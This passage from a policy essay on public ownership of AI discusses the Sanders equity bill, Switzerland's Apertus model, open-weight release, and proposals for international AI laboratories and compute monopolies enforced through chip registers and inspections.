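Unusually, public stakes appeal to both Sanders and Trump. The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by early December, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. When TIME asked whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had held no talks about a government investment as of July, and neither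 company had announced a deal by early December. Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia.

The Sanders bill had little chance in the outgoing Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* lists their main AI priorities as electricity bills, independent safety assessments and legal liability rather than public ownership.

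### A shareholder that writes the rules

A $7 trillion stake would give the government a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. If a law requiring six months of safety tests before each release cut the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and the promised payment would fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller payment but might never know whether the tests had prevented a disaster.

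In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that a government with shares in AI companies can't be a neutral regulator because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. American Action Forum adds that companies might use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors or to win public contracts.

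A defender could reply that the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company it regulates, because it takes 21% of taxable profits in federal corporation tax. A 5% stake would add little to that interest. But a 50% stake would more than double it and concentrate it in a few companies, so the argument is much weaker for the Sanders bill.

A company could also offer the government a stake to win favour. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* notes that the government had recently delayed the global release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered shares in exchange for permission, and the talks had begun more than a year earlier. Still, officials might find it harder to refuse requests from a company that is about to give the government $43 billion in stock.

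Public shareholders may also want the government to rescue a failing company. The bill forbids the fund from paying for a bailout, but Congress could fund one from elsewhere, and would face more pressure to do so if millions of people relied on the annual payment.

A fund that owned half of every major AI company would also gain little when one of them took customers from another. American Action Forum warns that the fund's directors could weaken competition even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct. The directors would all be pursuing the same goals, so an outsider would struggle to prove coordination. Less competition might improve safety, though, as it might under a single state project. But if the commission asked all the laboratories to delay their releases by six months, it might break the bill's rule against coordination.

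### A president who chooses the commissioners

The lists would limit the President's power but might not produce a balanced commission. Sanders's office says the nominees would come from "a list of bipartisan names", but one party can hold both the Senate majority leadership and the speakership. If the President belonged to the same party, it could choose the names, nominate them and confirm them. Each party would be limited to four commissioners, but four votes would be enough to control the commission, and the other three seats could go to sympathetic independents instead of the other party.

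From January 2027, Democratic leaders would write the lists and Trump would have to choose from them. He would have 30 days to nominate someone, but the bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so he could leave seats empty. The President could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though this protection might not hold up in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their dismissals.

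A president can influence a company without a public stake in it, as recent events at Nvidia suggest. In November its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the White House allegedly lobbied hard for his return. CBS News reports that Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. A public stake would give a president with such interests a more direct way to pressure the board. The Sanders bill bans commissioners, but not the President who nominates them, from owning AI shares.

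Supporters see the same influence as a benefit. Sanders points out that the commission would be accountable to the public, whereas today's AI executives are not. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". The bill would require the commission, unlike most private investors, to publish every vote each quarter and report once a year on what its directors had done. However, the annual report could omit confidential company information, which might include the most important safety decisions.

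The fund could also suffer from neglect. The bill would pay commissioners by the day and cap staff salaries below $200,000 a year, a fraction of what AI companies pay leading researchers. Seven commissioners and their staff would need to supervise perhaps dozens of companies, some of which make chips or robots rather than models. The government's existing portfolio has a similar weakness. In Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations says Washington has many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer".

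### Which rules have held in Norway and Alaska

Sanders cites the public funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. DeHaven objects that those funds invested revenue from oil and other resources that their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders answers that AI is also built on a public resource, in the form of the books, art, code and conversations used to train it. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it doesn't show why the public's share should be 50%. It also fits awkwardly with paying only Americans, since many of the people who produced that material live elsewhere.

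Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $2 trillion, but its rules keep it from running companies. It may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, and in practice it owns a small share of several thousand companies. It also invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies whose shares the fund holds. These limits have largely held. El-Sayed's campaign cites a different Norwegian example, the state's board seats at the energy company Equinor. Norway owns two thirds of Equinor, but its policy is generally to keep ministers and civil servants off the boards of such companies.

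Norway's guideline is that the government should spend, on average over time, no more than 3% of its fund a year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) describes this as a ban on spending more than 3% a year, but the government exceeded that figure during the pandemic in 2020. Parliament has mostly respected the guideline since 2001, when the figure was 4%, perhaps because the parties agree that future Norwegians should benefit too.

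Reason also points out that Norwegians argue over which companies are ethical enough to own. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because they might have forced the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The fund's ethical rules were thus weakest where they threatened a large part of its returns. The commission in the Sanders bill would face a sharper conflict between ethics and returns, because all of its money would be in AI.

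Alaska has protected the fund better than the payments to residents. A constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976 allows the state to invest the fund's principal but not spend it, while the dividend depends on ordinary law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the legislature has to approve the payment each year. Since then the dividend has competed with schools and other services for the same money. The findings in the Sanders bill list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The bill would leave the national dividend just as exposed, since Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend all of it on services instead.

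The Center Square reports another objection, that AI companies would leave the United States. The bill addresses this by treating a company that moves abroad as American if its former shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business remain in the country. Norway and Alaska never needed such a rule because their oil fields couldn't move. The rule would not stop researchers from founding their next company in London or Toronto.

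## Publicly built AI and open release

A government can also build its own AI system and let people choose between it and private ones. This public AI may be computing capacity, such as a data centre that lends chips to researchers who couldn't afford to rent them. It may also be a model that a public laboratory trains, or a website where people can use the model without owning the hardware to run it.

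Governments mean different things by public AI. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compare programmes from India to New York State. Some governments mainly buy from private suppliers, some fund networks of universities, and some work through companies in which the state has a large stake. Others run the service themselves, which Sitaraman and Parek call a public option. Buying is fastest, but it can leave a government dependent on a few firms and unable to judge what they sell.

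### Disciplining private suppliers

The fullest American proposal is *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre. Sitaraman and Pascal want the federal government to own data centres, train models and employ the people who run them. They would also regulate private AI companies much like railways, for example by stopping a cloud provider from favouring its own models. They claim that a public option would discipline private suppliers even if only the government used it, because officials who can do a job themselves can refuse a bad offer.

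Suppose the regional government of a Swiss canton translates a million pages a year. If it runs a public model on its own machines, each page costs 1 franc for computing and 3 francs for a person to correct the mistakes. A private model makes fewer mistakes, so correction costs only 2 francs a page, and the canton will pay the supplier up to 2 francs a page. Without the public model, the only alternative would be human translators at 30 francs a page, and a supplier with no rivals could charge up to 28. Having the public model available could therefore save the canton up to 26 million francs a year, even if it uses the private model for every page.

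This works only if the public model is the canton's next-best option. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have released models that anyone can download. If one of those would cost the canton 3.50 francs a page in total, the supplier can't charge more than 1.50, and the public model doesn't lower that limit. The public model is still a kind of insurance, since a company that gives away this year's model may not give away the next one.

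Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that the US government could hire the staff it would need. He works in the AI infrastructure industry, and calls it absurd to expect leading experts to be "affordable". He argues that people the government trained would leave unless it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He also argues that most of the money would be spent on duplicate data centres and models rather than on applications that help the public. I find this convincing as an objection to a public frontier laboratory, but weaker against a smaller project. Lockwood himself praises the American science agencies that have run national supercomputers for decades through contractors.

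Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a broader idea of public AI. According to Future of Good's *‘Activist’ tech company Mozilla to push for public AI infrastructure*, Mozilla argues in a 2024 paper that private investment leaves useful projects short of money, such as detecting illegal mines and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. It has asked lawmakers for measures including funding for open infrastructure, antitrust action and protections for workers (Tech Brew, 2024). But a hospital with a grant could match patients to trials using a private model, so a shortage of money for such projects doesn't show a need for a public model. Mozilla's definition also covers tools that private developers make for public purposes, and those developers would keep residual control.

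The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned a European version, Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025). The paper asks for transparent governance, public accountability and fair access to data and models. Bertelsmann Stiftung says the plan would support high-performance "capstone" models and smaller specialised ones, and maintain both over the long term. But a capstone model needs an enormous number of chips, and Europe buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia, an American company. Tarkowski and Sieker's follow-up, *European Public AI Policy Brief* (January 2026), calls for "sovereign" computing capacity to reduce such dependence. A European data centre would protect its users if an American cloud provider cut them off, but it would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips.

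### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a public language model called Apertus in September 2025. A core team of 17 trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model weights). Each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

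The developers followed unusually strict rules about data. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated programs should not copy. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team checked which sites refused AI programs in January 2025, then removed those sites' pages even from collections that others had made years earlier. The team also filtered out personal information and used a training method that skips some tokens, to make it harder for the model to reproduce its training text. In tests, the model rarely reproduced passages word for word, even when they had appeared 128 times in training.

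On most tests at release, Apertus was well behind private models of similar size that anyone could download. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, for the versions that follow users' instructions:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 64.2 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
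| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Common sense in several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

The team also wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland. Before the final stage of training, the larger of the Swiss Apertus models scored 60.2% on it and Qwen2.5 72B, from a Chinese company, scored 72.7%. But Apertus beat every "fully open" model in the comparison on knowledge questions in more than 40 languages. Developers of fully open models publish the data and code as well as the weights.

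Estimates of the overall gap differ. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a firm that uses Apertus, who thinks the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads the project, told ti&m that fully open models were a few months behind downloadable ones like DeepSeek's, which were a few months behind the commercial leaders. The test scores fit the engineer's estimate better. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 70.0% on MMLU for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, though it may have run the test differently.

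Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images, handle documents four times as long and reason before it answers. Swissinfo reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and a government-backed project in Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). But the Zurich agency Liip tested both versions and hasn't used either for a client, mainly because the answers strayed too often from the sources.

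The supercomputing centre had provided more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), and Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, also contributed (Swisscom, 2025). Funding continued after the launch. Swissinfo puts the government's funding for the wider Swiss AI Initiative at 20 million francs until 2028. The initiative gave research projects another 8.5 million GPU hours in its third round of grants and opened a fourth in 2026, according to EPFL's *4th Call for Large Projects*.

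### The gap in spending

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. By this rule, the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Outsiders' estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, are about three times as high.

In 2025, the year Apertus came out, Meta made about $72 billion of capital investments, largely in data centres. At that rate, it spent 20 million francs about every three hours. Renting the 10 million GPU hours might have cost another $20 million to $30 million, equal to about three more hours of Meta's investment.

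Larger countries have spent more, though often less than they planned. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers computing time, data and software. In January 2023, the task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that began a year later relied mainly on donations from companies, including cloud computing time from Amazon and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sitaraman and Pascal also describe a Department of Energy programme for which the President requested $455 million, less than Meta budgeted for every three days of 2025. They doubt that this would be enough.

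The European Union has the most ambitious plan. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The fund equals about a third of one year's investment by Meta, and the EU expects private investors to supply much of the money.

Whether a public model has to keep up with private ones depends on what it is for. Ticino's translations don't get worse when OpenAI releases a better model, and the documents stay under the canton's control. Researchers who need to know exactly what data a model was trained on can't use a private one. Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

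But some uses depend on keeping up with the newest private models. If criminals use a new private model to find flaws in a hospital's software, a public model that is two years older may miss those flaws. An older public model also does little to lower prices for things only the newest models can do. A public tutoring service could widen the gap between rich and poor pupils if wealthy families bought something much better. Those families might then see no reason to keep paying taxes for the public service.

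An older public model also doesn't make the frontier companies any less partial. Canton officials can use it instead of sending their documents to Wexcombe AI, but Wexcombe's founder still decides whether to release the company's flaw-finding model.

### Money, staff and users after the launch

BLOOM, an earlier public model, was neglected after its release. In 2022 a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer. With 176 billion parameters, it was one of the largest models that anyone could download. The collaboration had the funding and computing time to make a model but not to keep replacing it, and it wound down without training a full successor. Within a year, much smaller models were outperforming BLOOM.

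Apertus has already lasted longer than that, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Its funding runs only to 2028, and its staff are good recruits for private laboratories because they have helped train a 70-billion-parameter model. It also has to share Alps with fields such as astrophysics and plasma physics. According to Assodigitale's *Apertus resta un modello di ricerca* (2026), a summary of an Italian news report, Schlag said the available machines couldn't train a larger model than the one now in training for version 2.0. That model would have 500 to 700 billion parameters, with only some active at a time.

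A model with few users is harder to improve. Private developers learn from the reactions of millions of people, and university teams usually can't. Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren* reports that in September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton began offering Apertus 1.5 in its chatbot and will pass on feedback from users who agree. This may be the cheapest way to get more feedback, but the people whose feedback shapes the model will be a private company's customers rather than the Swiss public.

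Dependence on suppliers is harder to fix. The companies that donate to the American research resource could withdraw at any time, and some of them are firms that a public option is supposed to discipline. Alps runs on Nvidia chips. Even the main public website for Apertus belongs to Public AI, which SwissCommunity describes as an American non-profit.

Supporters of public AI often cite the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sells electricity in the American South. Its history begins with a government dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts that Henry Ford offered to lease the dam in 1921 and Congress turned him down. Congress set up the TVA in 1933, and President Franklin Roosevelt called it a "yardstick" for judging private prices. Its first household customers paid about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, when the national average was about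 5.5 cents.

Private utilities nearby then cut their prices, though electricity was getting cheaper in other regions too. The utilities complained that the yardstick was unfair, because the TVA could borrow from the government and charge part of the cost of its dams to flood control. In 1939 the TVA bought out the main private utility in Tennessee, so it no longer had a private supplier there to pressure into lowering prices.

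The TVA escaped neglect because its customers pay for it. A 1959 law let it sell bonds and required its power business to cover its own costs, and it still supplies about 10 million people. It has had other problems, however. In a 1949 study, the sociologist Philip Selznick found that it had won local support by handing its farm programme to groups that favoured wealthier farmers, which is close to capture. In 2025 President Trump dismissed several of its directors, and for months the board had too few members to make major decisions.

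A public data centre could fund itself by selling computing time, much as the TVA does by selling electricity. This wouldn't work for a free model, because anyone may run a copy and charge less than the public body does. Models also become outdated much faster than dams. Some of the TVA's dams have produced power for 90 years, whereas Apertus needed a major update after ten months.

Open-source software is a closer comparison, since it too is free to copy. OpenSSL protects passwords and payments on a large share of the world's websites. In 2014 researchers found that a flaw called Heartbleed had exposed such data for two years. At the time the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Technology companies pledged millions of dollars within weeks of the disclosure.

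Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022, tries to pay for maintenance before something breaks. By the end of 2024, it had put more than €20 million into about 60 open-source projects. This suggests that a government can maintain free software at low cost if it treats the work as routine. The Public AI Network's white paper, *Public AI*, calls for equally lasting support for AI. That would cost far more, because a model that falls behind needs another training run, whereas a few programmers can repair OpenSSL.

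### Releasing the weights

Apertus is both publicly built and openly released, and these are separate choices. A state could build a model and keep the weights secret, and companies such as Alibaba publish the weights of models that no public body had any part in. Once the weights are published, nobody has residual control over the model as a whole, and each person who runs a copy controls only that copy.

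Open release guards very well against some kinds of partiality. A developer can't raise the price of a copy that someone else runs, cut off a critic's access to it or quietly change its instructions. If Ticino's officials dislike how Apertus handles asylum documents, they can fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own examples. They could also keep their current version if a future Swiss government made the next one more flattering to ministers. Release therefore protects a finished model from drift and capture, because no single institution controls every copy.

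Open release does less about unintended partiality. Most people will use a model roughly as they find it, so a slant in the training data will spread with the copies. Users also need hardware to run the model. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual precision, so the larger Apertus model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than four times what the best consumer graphics cards have. Compression and the smaller model help, but most people will depend on a host, which writes the system prompt and can favour its own interests. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL said it neither ran the chatbot service nor managed its users' data.

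The developers of Apertus can't recall copies of the model, and the licence they chose, Apache 2.0, makes the permission to copy and use it irrevocable. Jaggi told ti&m that the team can't fully track how people use the model. The project's careful data rules can't change released copies either. If a newspaper blocks AI programs from collecting its articles in 2027, it can keep them out of the next version but not out of existing copies.

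The risk from release grows with the model's abilities. Safety training offers little protection, because a user can remove it. In 2023 three researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, including its 70-billion-parameter version, on a single chip for less than $200. Criminals gain little from Apertus, because it is weak at programming and they can download better models elsewhere. If a public laboratory had built Wexcombe's flaw-finding model and published the weights, hospitals and their attackers would have gained access to it on the same day.

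The laboratory could wait a year before publishing so that software firms could fix their products. During that year its director would hold residual control and face the same temptations as any other state operator. Sitaraman and Pascal leave the debate over open release out of their proposal, but a public laboratory with a frontier model would have to decide whether to release it openly.

Release also comes after most of the important choices have been made, such as which languages to include, what counts as toxic and how the model should answer questions on which people disagree. The Apertus team publishes its data recipes and a charter of the model's values, so outsiders can at least see and criticise these decisions. They could in principle change the recipe and train their own version from scratch, but that would take millions of GPU hours, so Jaggi, Schlag, their co-leader Antoine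 Bosselut and the people who allocate time on Alps will decide what goes into Apertus 2.0.

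## International laboratories and monopolies

Switzerland can't match the frontier companies' spending, but a large group of states might. Under several proposals, governments would pool their money, chips and researchers in one AI laboratory and direct it through a joint council. Some would let private companies keep competing with the laboratory, while others would make it the only place in the world allowed to develop the most powerful systems. The second kind resembles a plan that American officials drew up for atomic energy in 1946.

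### The atomic plans of 1946

Early that year Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control the atomic bomb. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of their thinking. The advisers concluded that inspectors alone couldn't enforce a ban on bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, so an inspector would have to guess its owner's intentions.

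The advisers therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium mines, and own and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. States could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Violations would be easier to recognise, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a large lead over the others.

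The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version let the Authority manage some dangerous plants instead of owning them, and it added punishments for states that broke the treaty. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any punishment, so Baruch insisted that none of them could use the veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls worked, but he set no date.

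Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

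In December, ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Some historians think the plan failed because of Baruch's position on the veto. Others think Stalin would have refused any plan, since his scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American designs. Nobody tried international ownership, so its advantages over inspection remain theoretical.

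### CERN and the proposals named after it

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory more often mention CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) attributes CERN's origin to particle accelerators becoming too expensive for universities and then for small countries. He sees the same trend in frontier AI.

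Each of CERN's member states has one vote in its Council. A simple majority settles most questions, though the members usually aim for near-unanimity. Contributions depend on national income, and under the treaty no state has to pay more than 25% of the total. Germany pays about a fifth but has no more votes than Slovakia. The treaty also bars CERN from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

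Control of CERN is less valuable because its results are published openly. If the Council favoured German physicists, everyone else could still read their papers. Politics still matters, however. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024.

People use "CERN for AI" to mean several things. Belfield distinguishes projects for AI in general, for socially useful AI, for AI safety and for frontier AI. A centre that lent computing time to universities or built models for medicine could publish nearly everything, as CERN does, but a frontier laboratory couldn't publish its weights without losing control over who used them. Belfield considers this a serious flaw in the comparison with CERN, because frontier AI has military uses and spies would try to steal it.

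### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most restrictive proposal. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. Member states would order cloud providers to block larger training runs elsewhere. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Training the larger version of Apertus took about six times the limit, so it would have been illegal for the Swiss universities to train it. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

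The consortium would first try to build systems that matched existing models but were provably safe. It would make them more capable only after that, and would stop whenever it couldn't prove that the next step was safe. Nobody can write such a proof today, so the laboratory might publish no new general-purpose model for many years. Hausenloy and colleagues accept slower progress in exchange for safety. But outsiders might struggle to tell justified caution from neglect, because there would be no rival laboratory for comparison.

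Unlike at CERN, researchers would work in separate groups on machines with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Some safety research would also have to stay secret. For instance, if the consortium learned how to get the same performance from a smaller model, others could use the method to make the largest models more powerful.

All member states would share the benefits. The first would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Later systems might automate much of the economy, and Hausenloy and colleagues want members to divide those gains "equitably" but do not offer a formula for doing so.

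The formula would matter a great deal. Suppose the consortium had $100 billion a year to distribute among 190 states. Equal shares would give each state about $526 million, which is more than $50,000 per person in Tuvalu and 36 cents per person in India. Dividing the money by population would give each state about $12 per person. Dividing it in proportion to contributions would send most of it to rich countries.

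The proposal also doesn't specify how many votes each state would have. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the consortium with a global limit on computing power, promises "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. But many member governments would not be democracies, and whether the democracies could outvote them would depend on how many votes each state had.

### An agency, a chip agreement and an allied laboratory

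Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, is more gradual. It would first create AI equivalents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't accept its safeguards. Domestic regulation would support both, and a joint laboratory would follow.

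| Part | First steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Risk assessments before large training runs; better security | Data-centre audits; approval before release |
| International AI Agency | National institutes test models and share the results | Common standards; remote monitoring; trial inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A register of the most advanced chips | Random audits; security features in the chips; no advanced chips for states that fail the agency's standards |
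| US-led allied partnership | A pilot project that orders the next generation of chips | Larger models; absorption of other frontier projects; agreements with rivals |

The partnership would reward states by supplying them with chips and punish them by cutting off the supply. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't protect itself for long by stockpiling them. Controlling the supply would also let the partnership absorb private laboratories without a ban. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it. If a new generation arrived every 18 months, a private laboratory such as Wexcombe AI could buy chips only when they were 18 months old, so it could still train models, but not at the frontier.

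The partnership would include the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies, but exclude China. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. He expects the US government to consult the others but make the decisions itself, because it would not accept being outvoted. The allies could object or leave, but would have no formal vote. The United States would therefore hold residual control, much as it would over a national project.

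Belfield still ranks the allied project above a private or purely national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a similar coalition, though with votes based on investment. One country would find it harder to turn such a project into a dictatorship, and the project would be easier to agree on than one under the United Nations, where the Security Council could deadlock. But the essay is undecided between the coalition and well-regulated private companies, because a joint project might be badly run or concentrate too much power.

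### Enforcing a monopoly

Both plans depend on detecting secret training. Suppose a member state has two million registered chips and moves 100,000 of them to a hidden data centre. If inspectors ask to see just 60 chips, picked at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Belfield adds that inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer, which takes longer to arrive from farther away.

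These checks work only for chips on the register, and a state that made its own chips could leave them off. A registered chip may also be in the right place but doing forbidden work, because data centres use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Inspectors could not treat every data centre as a violation, the way Lilienthal's advisers could treat every national enrichment plant. They would need to know roughly what the chips were computing, and companies would worry about their trade secrets. Belfield thinks cryptography could reveal the size of a computation without revealing its content. He suggests introducing such checks slowly, since the IAEA took 13 years to agree on a model for inspections.

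More efficient training would weaken any fixed limit. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years and 10^23 in under five. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improved. This might work for a while, but the ban would cover more laboratories each year, and more of them would be small enough to hide.

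Some states might openly refuse to join. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny them advanced chips, which might stop a middle-sized country but is much less likely to stop China. The United States would also be hard to cut off because its companies design most of the chips, though the allies that help make them could try. Baruch at least said who would punish violators and how a vote on punishment would work. The best answer to this objection is that a state might join for its own safety if its leaders came to believe that an uncontrolled system built anywhere could harm them, but states have not yet reached that point.

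States outside an allied monopoly would have good reason to fear it. Even if Belfield's partnership included the whole European Union, it would cover only about one in seven of the world's people. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India.

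Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict China's access to chips, and that his chip agreement would at least let it regain access by accepting inspections. He also argues that rivals would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because its leaders would have to secretly persuade several governments to agree to one. This would do little to reassure rivals if the United States only had to consult its allies before acting.

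### Problems among the members

Sharing a laboratory gives more people the chance to steal from it. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most useful spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join the ban but admit only a few carefully chosen researchers to the most advanced work. Belfield would put American security agencies in charge of the partnership's data centres, with strict vetting and windowless workrooms, though he admits this would put off recruits. Either approach would reduce the risk of theft but leave most members unable to see whether the laboratory was serving them.

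A council of many governments may be slow to decide. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted partly by contributions, and worries that any of them could lead to deadlock. Delay would do less harm if the laboratory had a true monopoly, since no rival could overtake it. In an emergency, however, even a day could be too long. The members could let a director halt a model at once and require the council's approval to restart it. But the director would still run the laboratory between meetings, and a council that met four times a year might not notice if the laboratory's purpose gradually changed.

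Members may also fail to pay on time. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed to build in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each. The members expected to spend around €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to start research in 2034 and raised their cost estimate by another €5 billion, to roughly €25 billion.

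Unpaid contributions were part of the problem. The White House asked Congress for $160 million for ITER for 2008, but Congress provided about $11 million, none of it for construction. The treaty obliged the United States to pay its share, but the other members couldn't force Congress to approve the money. Members also deliver most of their share as parts instead of cash, so that their own industries gain experience. For example, Europe and South Korea each make sections of the same steel vessel, and managers had to order repairs after some sections didn't fit together properly. An AI laboratory would suffer more from such delays, because a data centre that opened three years late might have chips two generations old.

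ITER has nevertheless survived wars, changes of government and huge cost overruns. Its treaty barred members from withdrawing for the first ten years, and a member that withdraws later still owes its share of the construction costs. An AI laboratory could copy these rules but collect contributions in cash, as CERN does. Belfield would also ask members to fund one computing cluster at a time, as CERN's members did with accelerators. They could then stop after a failed pilot instead of paying for decades.

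The member that hosts the computers would be the hardest to control. During the Second World War, Britain gave its atomic research to the American project and sent scientists to work on it. President Roosevelt promised that cooperation would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended it, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. If the United States hosted a joint AI laboratory, it could likewise cut off its partners once the laboratory had succeeded.

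Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small host couldn't easily seize the laboratory, but it couldn't defend the laboratory from a large power either. The Forethought essay instead proposes putting half the data centres in the United States and giving the leaders of all nine founding states access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

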